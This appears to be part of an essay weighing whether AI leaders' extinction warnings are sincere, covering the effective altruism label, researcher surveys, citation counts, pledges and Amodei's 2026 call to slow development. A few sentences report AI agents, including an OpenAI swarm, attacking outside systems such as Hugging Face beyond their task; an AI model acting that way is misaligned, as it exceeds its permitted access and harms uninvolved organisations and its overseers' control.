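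Others pointed out that people speak loosely in interviews and that a journalist had selected these few sentences. An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist thought the quotations gave a misleading picture on their own, but found many of the criticisms uncharitable.

This defence works well for "I don't identify with that terminology", because Daniela Amodei is the authority on what she calls herself, whatever her ties to the movement. It works less well for "outdated". Thousands of people were still using the term, and Karnofsky had spent most of his career at organisations close to the movement. A commenter also found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described both of them as "excited about effective altruism". She may have lost her enthusiasm over the next eight years, but she evidently knew the subject well.

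Askell's remark is the most interesting because it could be literally true and still mislead. One critic said that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would picture somewhere like Google, where you might occasionally run into an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many of the company's early employees came from the movement, which makes the critic's complaint fair.

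burner2 guessed that Anthropic was keeping its distance because the label had acquired bad associations. This is plausible after FTX and the board crisis, but the interview can't confirm it, since a person who had honestly drifted away would have given much the same answers. In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared her position to agreeing with parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. That is a more accurate description, and it suggests that the first one had not gone down well.

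Her brother also denies being a member, but he still warns about AI risk. In the January 2026 essay that attacked "doomerism", he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The government's campaign began days after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Hassabis also called for a slowdown. AI agents had recently broken into the systems of several outside organisations, which gave the leaders a new reason to worry.

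On the Monday, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

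*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth wrote this in February, when Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had little to do with extinction, and a person can oppose mass surveillance without being a longtermist, but by using the label Hegseth could attribute the company's refusal to its ideology.

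David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had used the same approach earlier. In November 2025, he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" with links to Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025).

The movement had critics on the left too. That September, Futrelle (2026) wrote in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of.

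Peter Singer was one of the few prominent people to embrace the label. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), a post on his newsletter, he credited the movement with saving lives and with having been right about AI for years. He added that he was not a doomer himself. As a retired philosopher who helped inspire the movement, Singer had little to lose by defending it, unlike Amodei, who was about to sell shares in his company to the public.

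The leaders did not withdraw their warnings. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation on AI, and Altman and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. (A company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of in a prospectus, so this is better evidence that the claim survived than that anyone at Anthropic believed it.)

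Much of the public was worried too. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but one poll can't show growth, and the break-ins by AI agents might explain a rise better than the government's posts. If that 63% holds for American adults, about 170 million people share the worry. Singer puts the number of effective altruists at tens of thousands worldwide. The movement may have influenced many of the worried Americans through books and newspapers, but hardly any of them can be members with an ideology to promote.

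### How a label discredits a warning

A memo by a political adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House in September, shows the method clearly. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and describe it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also associates the movement with veganism, abortion, rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried, and accuses it of putting "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo note that the memo does not directly tie Amodei to most of these.

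A reader who dislikes the list will trust Amodei less and may then dismiss his warning without considering whether an AI could escape human control. This is the genetic fallacy with an extra step, because the adviser first assigns the belief to a source and then makes that source look ridiculous.

Attributing several leaders' views to one movement also makes them look like a single source. If the heads of four competing companies are all repeating a movement's doctrine, their agreement on a slowdown means much less. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, makes a claim of this kind in The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. He describes a premeditated effort, through a network of charities and political committees, to win public support for a slowdown.

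This objection applies to advocacy groups but not to the leaders. The groups do coordinate, and readers are entitled to know who pays them. A coordinated campaign to persuade voters would not explain why Musk, who feared AI before most of these groups existed, agreed with Amodei. The break-ins gave all four men a reason to agree that was unrelated to the movement.

The accusation of being an effective altruist is also hard to escape, because Amodei's critics can treat a denial as concealment and agreement as a confession. Critics have used the label even against people with very different politics. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking Trump to have powerful models examined before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists' role in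 the group's origins led some of Trump's allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. That may be a fair question about the organisers, but effective altruists' influence is unlikely to explain Bannon's views.

Singer agrees with the memo that effective altruists have influence, writing that they "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. But both supporters and opponents of the movement have reasons to exaggerate its power, whether to claim credit or to assign blame. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of that power.

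### What silence is worth

Once being associated with a movement can hurt a leader, one who learned from it has a reason not to mention it. Silence is then weaker evidence that the movement didn't influence them.

| Reputation of the movement | Chance the leader credits it, if there is a debt | Chance the leader credits it, if there is none | Probability of a debt after silence | Probability of a debt after a credit |
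|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 5% | 34% | 91% |
| Costly | 5% | 0.1% | 49% | 98% |

When naming a movement is harmless, a leader's silence about it lowers the probability that it influenced them from 50% to 34%. When naming it could hurt their reputation, silence lowers the probability only to 49%, because almost everyone keeps quiet. Acknowledging the movement then becomes more convincing evidence of influence, since a leader would have no reason to invent a connection that could only embarrass them.

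Amodei's writing fits this pattern, though not perfectly. In June 2016 he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public discussion, and argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking such scenarios. Ten years later, Amodei criticised the argument about power-seeking at length without naming anyone who had made it. At the start of his November 2026 essay, he recalls joining the field in 2014 and quickly coming to understand the risks, but he names no thinker or movement and leaves out his 2013 debate with Yudkowsky.

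FTX and the board crisis might explain this habit of leaving arguments unattributed. Another possible explanation is that a scientific paper needs references and an essay for the public doesn't. The government's September campaign can't explain the habit, because he had already left the argument unattributed in January.

In the example, silence still slightly lowers the probability of a debt, so it is not evidence of a hidden one either. The best place to look for a hidden debt is records from before November 2022, such as the transcript of the 2013 debate, because leaders then had much less reason to hide a connection with effective altruism.

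## Surveys and citation counts

If AI company leaders fear extinction only because of their friends or their shares, researchers with different friends and no shares should be much less worried. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about this four times since 2016. In 2024 she and her colleagues received responses from 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that more than half put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 10% or higher, and he uses this result to defend the leaders' motives. Of the respondents, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

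In a newer survey with similar results, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### Who answered Grace's questions

Grace explains her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 survey, which used much the same method. She wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone she could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, and paid those who took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 15% (2,778 people) responded. Grace writes that "tens of thousands" of people did not respond in 2024, so the share was probably lower that year. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 8% took part.

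A low response rate skews a survey's results if worried people are more likely to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording. The median answer was never higher than 10%, so these figures evidently include people who said exactly 10%. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, the share among all those invited would be only 6% to 8%. That assumption is absurdly pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the views of the 85% who didn't answer.

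Grace has some evidence that people worried about AI did not dominate the sample. She asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Even if all of them were AI safety enthusiasts who gave a probability of 10% or more, 34% to 46% of the remaining respondents would have done the same.

She also found that people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median answer of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Few of them can have belonged to the circles around Yudkowsky or Ord, so this is the best evidence in her surveys that the fear has spread well beyond those circles. It is weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since these respondents had thought about it least.

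Some groups also respond less often than others. Grace found that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and generally expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also responded less often but were more worried, so their lower response rate would make the results understate concern. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that respondents to a 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had less impressive citation records. Surveys like these may therefore underrepresent eminent researchers and people who work at the companies.

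Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% when asked a question adapted from Grace's before the event began. The researchers who answered Grace's original question gave 5%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

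### Who wrote the questions, and how

The people who run these surveys have ties to the leaders' circles. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations under various logos, including those of Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky's in Berkeley. The response rate was 8% to 9% with each logo, so the names don't seem to have attracted many sympathisers. Allan Dafoe, one of Zhang's co-authors, later read drafts for both Altman and Amodei.

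This matters more for the questions than for the response rate. "Permanent and severe disempowerment" is very close to the longtermists' definition of existential risk. A researcher who had never thought about the idea could learn it from the question and estimate its probability seconds later. Grace also acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between literal extinction and other disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control.

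She tested the wording by randomly giving each person one of three questions. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause such a disaster, one asked the same about the next 100 years, and one asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. The median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other two. This is odd because a disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a vivid cause seems to have raised the estimates.

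Asking in a different format can greatly lower estimates of extinction risk. In 2023 Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. If the researchers Grace surveyed had reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would have dropped to about 1 in 20 million.

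Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Many of her respondents also gave far more than 5%, and they are unlikely to have all meant tiny fractions. These answers are reasonable, but the surveys are much better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than that they believe in any particular probability.

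Polls of the public raise similar problems. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, the most common fears were losing jobs (64%) and coming to depend on AI for thinking (56%). People may agree that extinction is likely when a pollster mentions it, but worry more about other things.

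Polls also don't show where people got the idea that AI is dangerous. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets a *Politico* poll as a sign that Americans believe what AI leaders tell them. They may, but they could also have got the idea from decades of films about murderous computers.

### Experts who did not know the term

Researchers outside the companies could have read the same books as the leaders, in which case their agreement would not be independent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a rough check. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked how well they knew the vocabulary. He received 111 replies.

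Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of the term, which understates their familiarity with it. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. So at least about 30% of the sample accepted something like Omohundro's conclusion without knowing the standard term for it even fairly well. They might have met the argument in plain language, seen the idea in fiction such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or worked it out for themselves.

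Of these experts, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

Those who knew the term better were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field suggests some sceptics may not know the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could easily have come first.

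The correlation may also be largely due to about ten safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came through the fellowship that funded the study. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If working in industry made people exaggerate the danger, the industry average should be lower than the academic one. It was higher, but the sample included only about 18 people from industry, and there is no sign that any of them ran a company, so this is weak evidence against the commercial explanation.

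Field also tested whether short readings changed people's opinions. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts, including part of Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us", which Amodei says had a profound impact on him. The others were a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the four changed opinions much.

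This doesn't undermine Amodei's account. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each reading, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. An expert who reads an extract for five minutes during a survey is also in a very different position from a teenager who comes across the essay in a magazine and has 25 years to think about it.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who work on AI every day might become worried because of what they see at work rather than what they read. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Over half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

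Staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI could already do, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. They also drew a similar link between automation of their own jobs and unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their experiences of AI, not in their theories of the economy.

That is plausible, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and its staff may own shares that would gain value from that progress. The surveys also used different methods. The public sample came from an online panel of 10,980 volunteers, weighted to match the population, and had a "don't know" option that 12% to 21% chose, depending on the question. The 1,334 staff answered an internal company poll that let them skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

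Sacher and colleagues asked about AI's abilities and economic effects, but not about where the staff's ideas came from. People who expect AI to become very capable may fear it, since a more capable machine would be more dangerous if it went wrong, but they may just as easily share Kurzweil's delight. A survey of what shaped the staff's views would have to ask what they had read and believed before Anthropic hired them, and would ideally ask rejected applicants the same questions.

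### Counting Bostrom in 270 publications

Citation counts don't depend on who answers a survey, because they include every text in the collection, whether or not its author would have replied. Harris counted mentions of Asimov and *The Terminator* in 270 publications on the moral standing of AI, and also searched them for philosophers and movements. An earlier systematic search had identified 294 publications, and he could find the full text of 270. When he searched for a person, he left out anything that person had written.

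| Search term | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | 107 | 39.6% |
| "Science fiction" | 101 | 37.4% |
| Bostrom | 71 | 26.6% |
| Kurzweil | 50 | 18.5% |
| Yudkowsky | 35 | 13.0% |
| "Mind crime" | 13 | 4.8% |
| "Effective altruism" | 7 | 2.6% |

Bostrom appears about ten times as often as effective altruism, but neither count is a safe measure of how much the movement's thinkers mattered to this field. The name count may understate their influence, since the movement was only named in 2011 and earlier publications could not have used the term, while scholars can cite Bostrom without caring what movement he belongs to. Singer tops the table, more likely because he is one of the best-known philosophers of animal rights than because he helped inspire effective altruism.

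Harris learned more by reading the publications. He concluded that authors had often cited the transhumanists, including Bostrom, but that for some years this had little direct influence on the debate about AI rights. Authors more often cited them on what technology might do to *human* society. A search for "Bostrom" doesn't distinguish between these uses, or between a name in a footnote and one that an entire argument depends on. It also misses authors who used his ideas without naming him.

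Distinctive phrases can be easier to trace than names. Bostrom and his associates used "mind crime" for the killing of conscious beings inside a computer simulation. When Harris searched Google Scholar for the phrase together with Bostrom's name, he got 33 results, at least half of them apparently by writers connected with effective altruism. The phrase was therefore much less widely used than Bostrom's name.

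Even when two writers use the same unusual phrase, one may not have taken it from the other. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who worries about suffering in machines, coined "suffering subroutines" in 2011, partly because he liked the alliteration. Two years later Meghan Winsby used the same phrase in a paper's title, and Tomasik thought this might be a coincidence.

### How to count what executives say

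The same method would be harder to apply to company leaders. A search for "Bostrom" would find Altman's first post on machine intelligence in 2015 but miss his second, although both are about the same danger. A search for "Eliezer" would find Altman's 2026 talk about three endgames and count it as a mention like any other, although he called the "Eliezer plan" terrible.

A useful dataset would include essays, interviews, testimony and released emails, and would record for each statement:

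- the speaker, date and audience, and anyone known to have helped write it;
- whether the leader raised the subject or was answering a question about it;
- which danger the leader described, such as an indifferent machine, a tyrant or a home-made plague;
- every thinker, book or movement named, and whether the leader agreed with it;
- any distinctive phrase or example, with its earliest known source.

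The study would also need texts in which leaders discuss AI without mentioning extinction, to show how unusual such mentions are. Statements by Pichai and Nadella, who sound less worried, would provide a comparison. The possible sources would have to include Joy, Omohundro and plenty of science fiction as well as Bostrom, or the software would attribute other people's ideas to Bostrom. Two people should classify each statement separately, because they will sometimes disagree about whether a leader is endorsing a thinker or being polite.

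Joy's influence on Amodei would be a good test of the method. Amodei acknowledged it in a 2026 essay but says it dates from about 2000, so a researcher could exclude that essay and check whether anything in his earlier statements points to Joy. If nothing does, the method can miss even an influence that a leader calls profound.

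## Conduct, commercial interest and sincerity

AI company leaders own shares in the companies building the technology they warn about, so they may have reasons to talk about extinction whether or not they expect it. Alexander answers critics who suspect that the warnings advertise AI, distract people from the harm it already does, or justify rules that keep smaller competitors out. Another possibility is that leaders believe in the danger but let their interests affect what they do about it.

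| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders gave the warnings before they could profit from them, and accept losses to reduce the danger | They refuse precautions that cost them little |
| Advertising | Leaders warn most when they need customers or investors, and other AI sellers copy them | Other sellers with as much to gain dismiss the danger |
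| Distraction | Leaders bring up extinction when people complain about bias or privacy, and those complaints get less attention | Attention to present harms holds steady or grows |
| Shutting out rivals | Leaders support rules that only large companies can afford to follow | They support rules that exempt small companies |
| Sincere belief bent by interest | The fear is old, but leaders prefer remedies that keep their own company ahead | They accept a remedy that costs them their lead |

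The advertising explanation fits poorly with what other people who sell AI have said. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that AI runs on, but he told The New Yorker in 2023 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. If talk of extinction sold AI, both men would have had good reason to join in. Such talk might still help a young company with no product look important, as OpenAI was in 2015.

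The AI safety laws in California and New York also fit poorly with the idea that leaders want to shut out small rivals, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei points out in his January 2026 essay. OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, although Altman had asked Congress for regulation the year before. This opposition counts against the view that he wanted heavy rules to crush start-ups, but also against taking his request at face value.

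### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't committed to anything by it. Signing a sentence about extinction is close to cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone who didn't hold the belief would lose a lot by doing it.

Suppose delaying a new model for six months would cost a company $2 billion, but looking responsible would bring it $500 million worth of goodwill and recruits. A leader who was only pretending to worry would release the model to avoid the net loss of $1.5 billion. One who thought the delay would prevent something terrible might accept that loss. Delaying would therefore be good evidence that the leader's worry was sincere.

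Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that 90% of sincere leaders and 70% of insincere ones would sign the statement. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, so a signature is weak evidence of sincerity. If 30% of sincere leaders and 3% of insincere ones would accept the delay, the ratio is 10, so accepting it is much stronger evidence. Not delaying is only weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere leaders wouldn't delay either (the ratio is 70% ÷ 97% = 0.72).

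A leader who agrees to a joint delay reveals less about their beliefs than one who delays alone, because a company keeps its place in the market and loses much less if every competitor delays too. But a joint delay may well be the better policy.

### Alexander's case for sincerity

Alexander thinks the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He argues that experts without AI companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

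Alexander cites Grace's survey of researchers, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this is true of Hinton only after he left Google in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried about AI destroying humanity.

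These experts' fear of AI shows that people can fear it without profiting from doing so, but it doesn't show that any particular company leader is afraid. Similarly, a recommendation from independent doctors doesn't show that a drug's manufacturer cares whether the drug works.

The early statements are much stronger evidence of sincerity. Amodei was discussing AI catastrophe in 2013, and Musk and Altman were warning about it before they founded OpenAI, so they cannot have invented the fear to promote companies that did not yet exist. Musk and Altman did have some financial interest in AI, since Musk had invested in DeepMind and Altman ran a firm that invested in start-ups. In June 2015 Altman told an audience that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first, and he may have sincerely believed both.

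However, an early statement can't show that a later one is free of commercial influence. In November 2023, more than eight years after his blog posts about extinction, Altman told an interviewer he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" the only specific downside he mentioned was labour market upheaval. Years of working on AI may have reassured him, or the fear may have become inconvenient. Either way, he warned less as OpenAI had more to sell, the opposite of what the advertising explanation predicts.

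Alexander's point about dumb plots is also reasonable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that a company would take a considerable risk by using extinction to distract people, because frightened politicians would probably regulate it more. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played dangers down. But the plot is only dumb if someone acts on the warning, and a vague enough warning can bring prestige without provoking regulation.

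### How the warnings could help the companies

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how a warning could benefit a company even if the speaker is sincere, so critics don't need to show that anyone is lying. Ordinary hype concerns a product that is due soon, so people notice when it disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, which nobody can check now.

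AGI suits this well, because people disagree about what it is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits. He argues that fear, like hope, helps sustain the hype. If AI might save or destroy humanity, it seems urgent and unavoidable, and the people building it look like responsible guardians. He also mentions Altman's venture Worldcoin, which offers people a digital identity for the age of AI and so sells a remedy for problems that Altman's other company, OpenAI, is helping to create.

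This explains well why investors might tolerate frightening talk. But an honest warning could have the same effects, so the explanation doesn't show whether leaders are sincere. The paper also treats people with opposite aims as part of one political programme. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that existential fears reinforce "calls for unregulated progress", but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the research. Andreessen does want progress without regulation, but he lists existential risk among his enemies.

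Some of the warnings have also become easier to check since he wrote. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction before it is too late, but in September 2026 Amodei predicted how much damage AI agents might be able to do within a year.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects other accusations. Some critics say that talk of extinction helps recruit people to the companies causing present harms. Others say that wealthy people focus on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. The second accusation might explain their priorities, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues think that stereotypes of two hostile camps hide a lot of agreement, including support for many of the same rules. They say people still disagree about whether companies benefit from directing attention to existential risk.

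### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument, which David Thorstad, Timnit Gebru and a *Nature* editorial have all made in some form. In the reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects, and these draw attention away from the harm AI does today:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
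- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

They find little evidence that talk of extinction caused any of these. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already dominated policy debates in other industries. Google publicly apologised in 2024 for inaccurate and biased images, which a company trying to keep attention on the distant future would not do. That year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

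Even if all four effects were real, attention to extinction need not reduce attention to other problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. They accept that some distraction is possible, since a regulator can't work on everything at once.

One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so the researchers were not entirely neutral. Their evidence is mostly about what happened to the public debate. A leader could try to distract people and fail, so this evidence counts more strongly against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns than against the claim that some executive hoped it would.

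### Promises by OpenAI and Anthropic

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety. It said the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

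A company that kept this promise would be giving up its business, which would be about the strongest evidence of sincerity it could give. Making the promise required almost no sacrifice, though, because OpenAI would decide which projects shared its values and how close they were. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away. That September Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could keep competing without clearly breaking its promise by saying that Anthropic was not close enough or did not share its values.

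Anthropic made a more specific promise, its best known, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it said it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not, arguing that less careful companies would then determine how fast AI developed. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the company kept finding its rules "too rigid", and that some of the lines it had drawn turned out to be "silly in retrospect".

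Revising a rule that measures the wrong thing is reasonable, but the company removed a commitment that might have become very expensive after it had already gained from making it. Amodei writes in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of "some responsible or positive practice", and some probably joined because of the promise to pause. The change fits quite well with the idea that commercial interest distorts belief, but a sincere leader might also have made it after concluding that a lone pause would achieve nothing.

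### The pledge to give away 80%

Amodei also writes in his January essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company has promised to match their donations.

Amodei gives no deadline, recipient or legal mechanism in his sentence about the founders' pledge. A public pledge is normally a moral commitment, and courts enforce promises to charity only in some circumstances. The pledge becomes binding when a founder transfers the shares to a charity, or to a fund that can only give them to charities, because the founder cannot then take them back. If the founders haven't done this, we have to trust them to keep the pledge.

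Even a binding pledge would be stronger evidence that the founders aren't greedy than that they fear AI, because someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could give away just as much. The founders would also still have a reason to make the company grow. A founder who pledged 80% of a $10 billion stake would keep $2 billion, or $4 billion if the stake doubled. The donation would rise from $8 billion to $16 billion, so someone who cared only about the charities would want the company to succeed even more.

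Amodei writes that people leading the AI boom should give away "both their wealth and their power". The pledge covers only the wealth.

### What people gave up

Resignations are more convincing because the people who resign often lose money immediately. Alexander lists several. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later backed down, but he didn't know it would. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

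They would have been foolish to do this for an advertising campaign. Their resignations are strong evidence that some people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence about the leaders, who stayed. Coxon accused the leaders of taking an unacceptable risk. They might share his fear but disagree that leaving would help, or they might be less afraid than they claim.

Anthropic's most expensive public stand was its refusal in February 2026 to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan adds that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation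 in September.

This suggests that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes lose business over a principle, but not that they expect extinction.

Amodei wrote in January that people had advised Anthropic to stop disagreeing with the government about policy, but that its valuation had grown more than sixfold in a year of such disagreement. He intended this to encourage other companies, but it also means that Anthropic's policy statements had not been a very costly signal of its sincerity up to then.

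### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was fundamentally untenable. He argued that AI is easy to build, so if one company held back, others would soon catch up. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He hoped only for a "slight moderation", in which the democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips and use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

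In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

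He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The two essays conflict less than the quotations suggest. In January, Amodei allowed for "much more significant action" if stronger evidence of concrete danger appeared, and the summer's events were evidence of that kind. He also thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. In November he still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

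Karpf notes that the call for a slowdown came when Anthropic was ahead, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown appeals most to the company in the lead, so the timing fits the idea that commercial interest distorted Amodei's belief. It also fits sincere belief, because Amodei had just seen the dangerous behaviour he described.

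Anthropic's unilateral step required the least sacrifice of the three. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose its lead. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan more practical, but it also makes support for it weaker evidence of sincerity.

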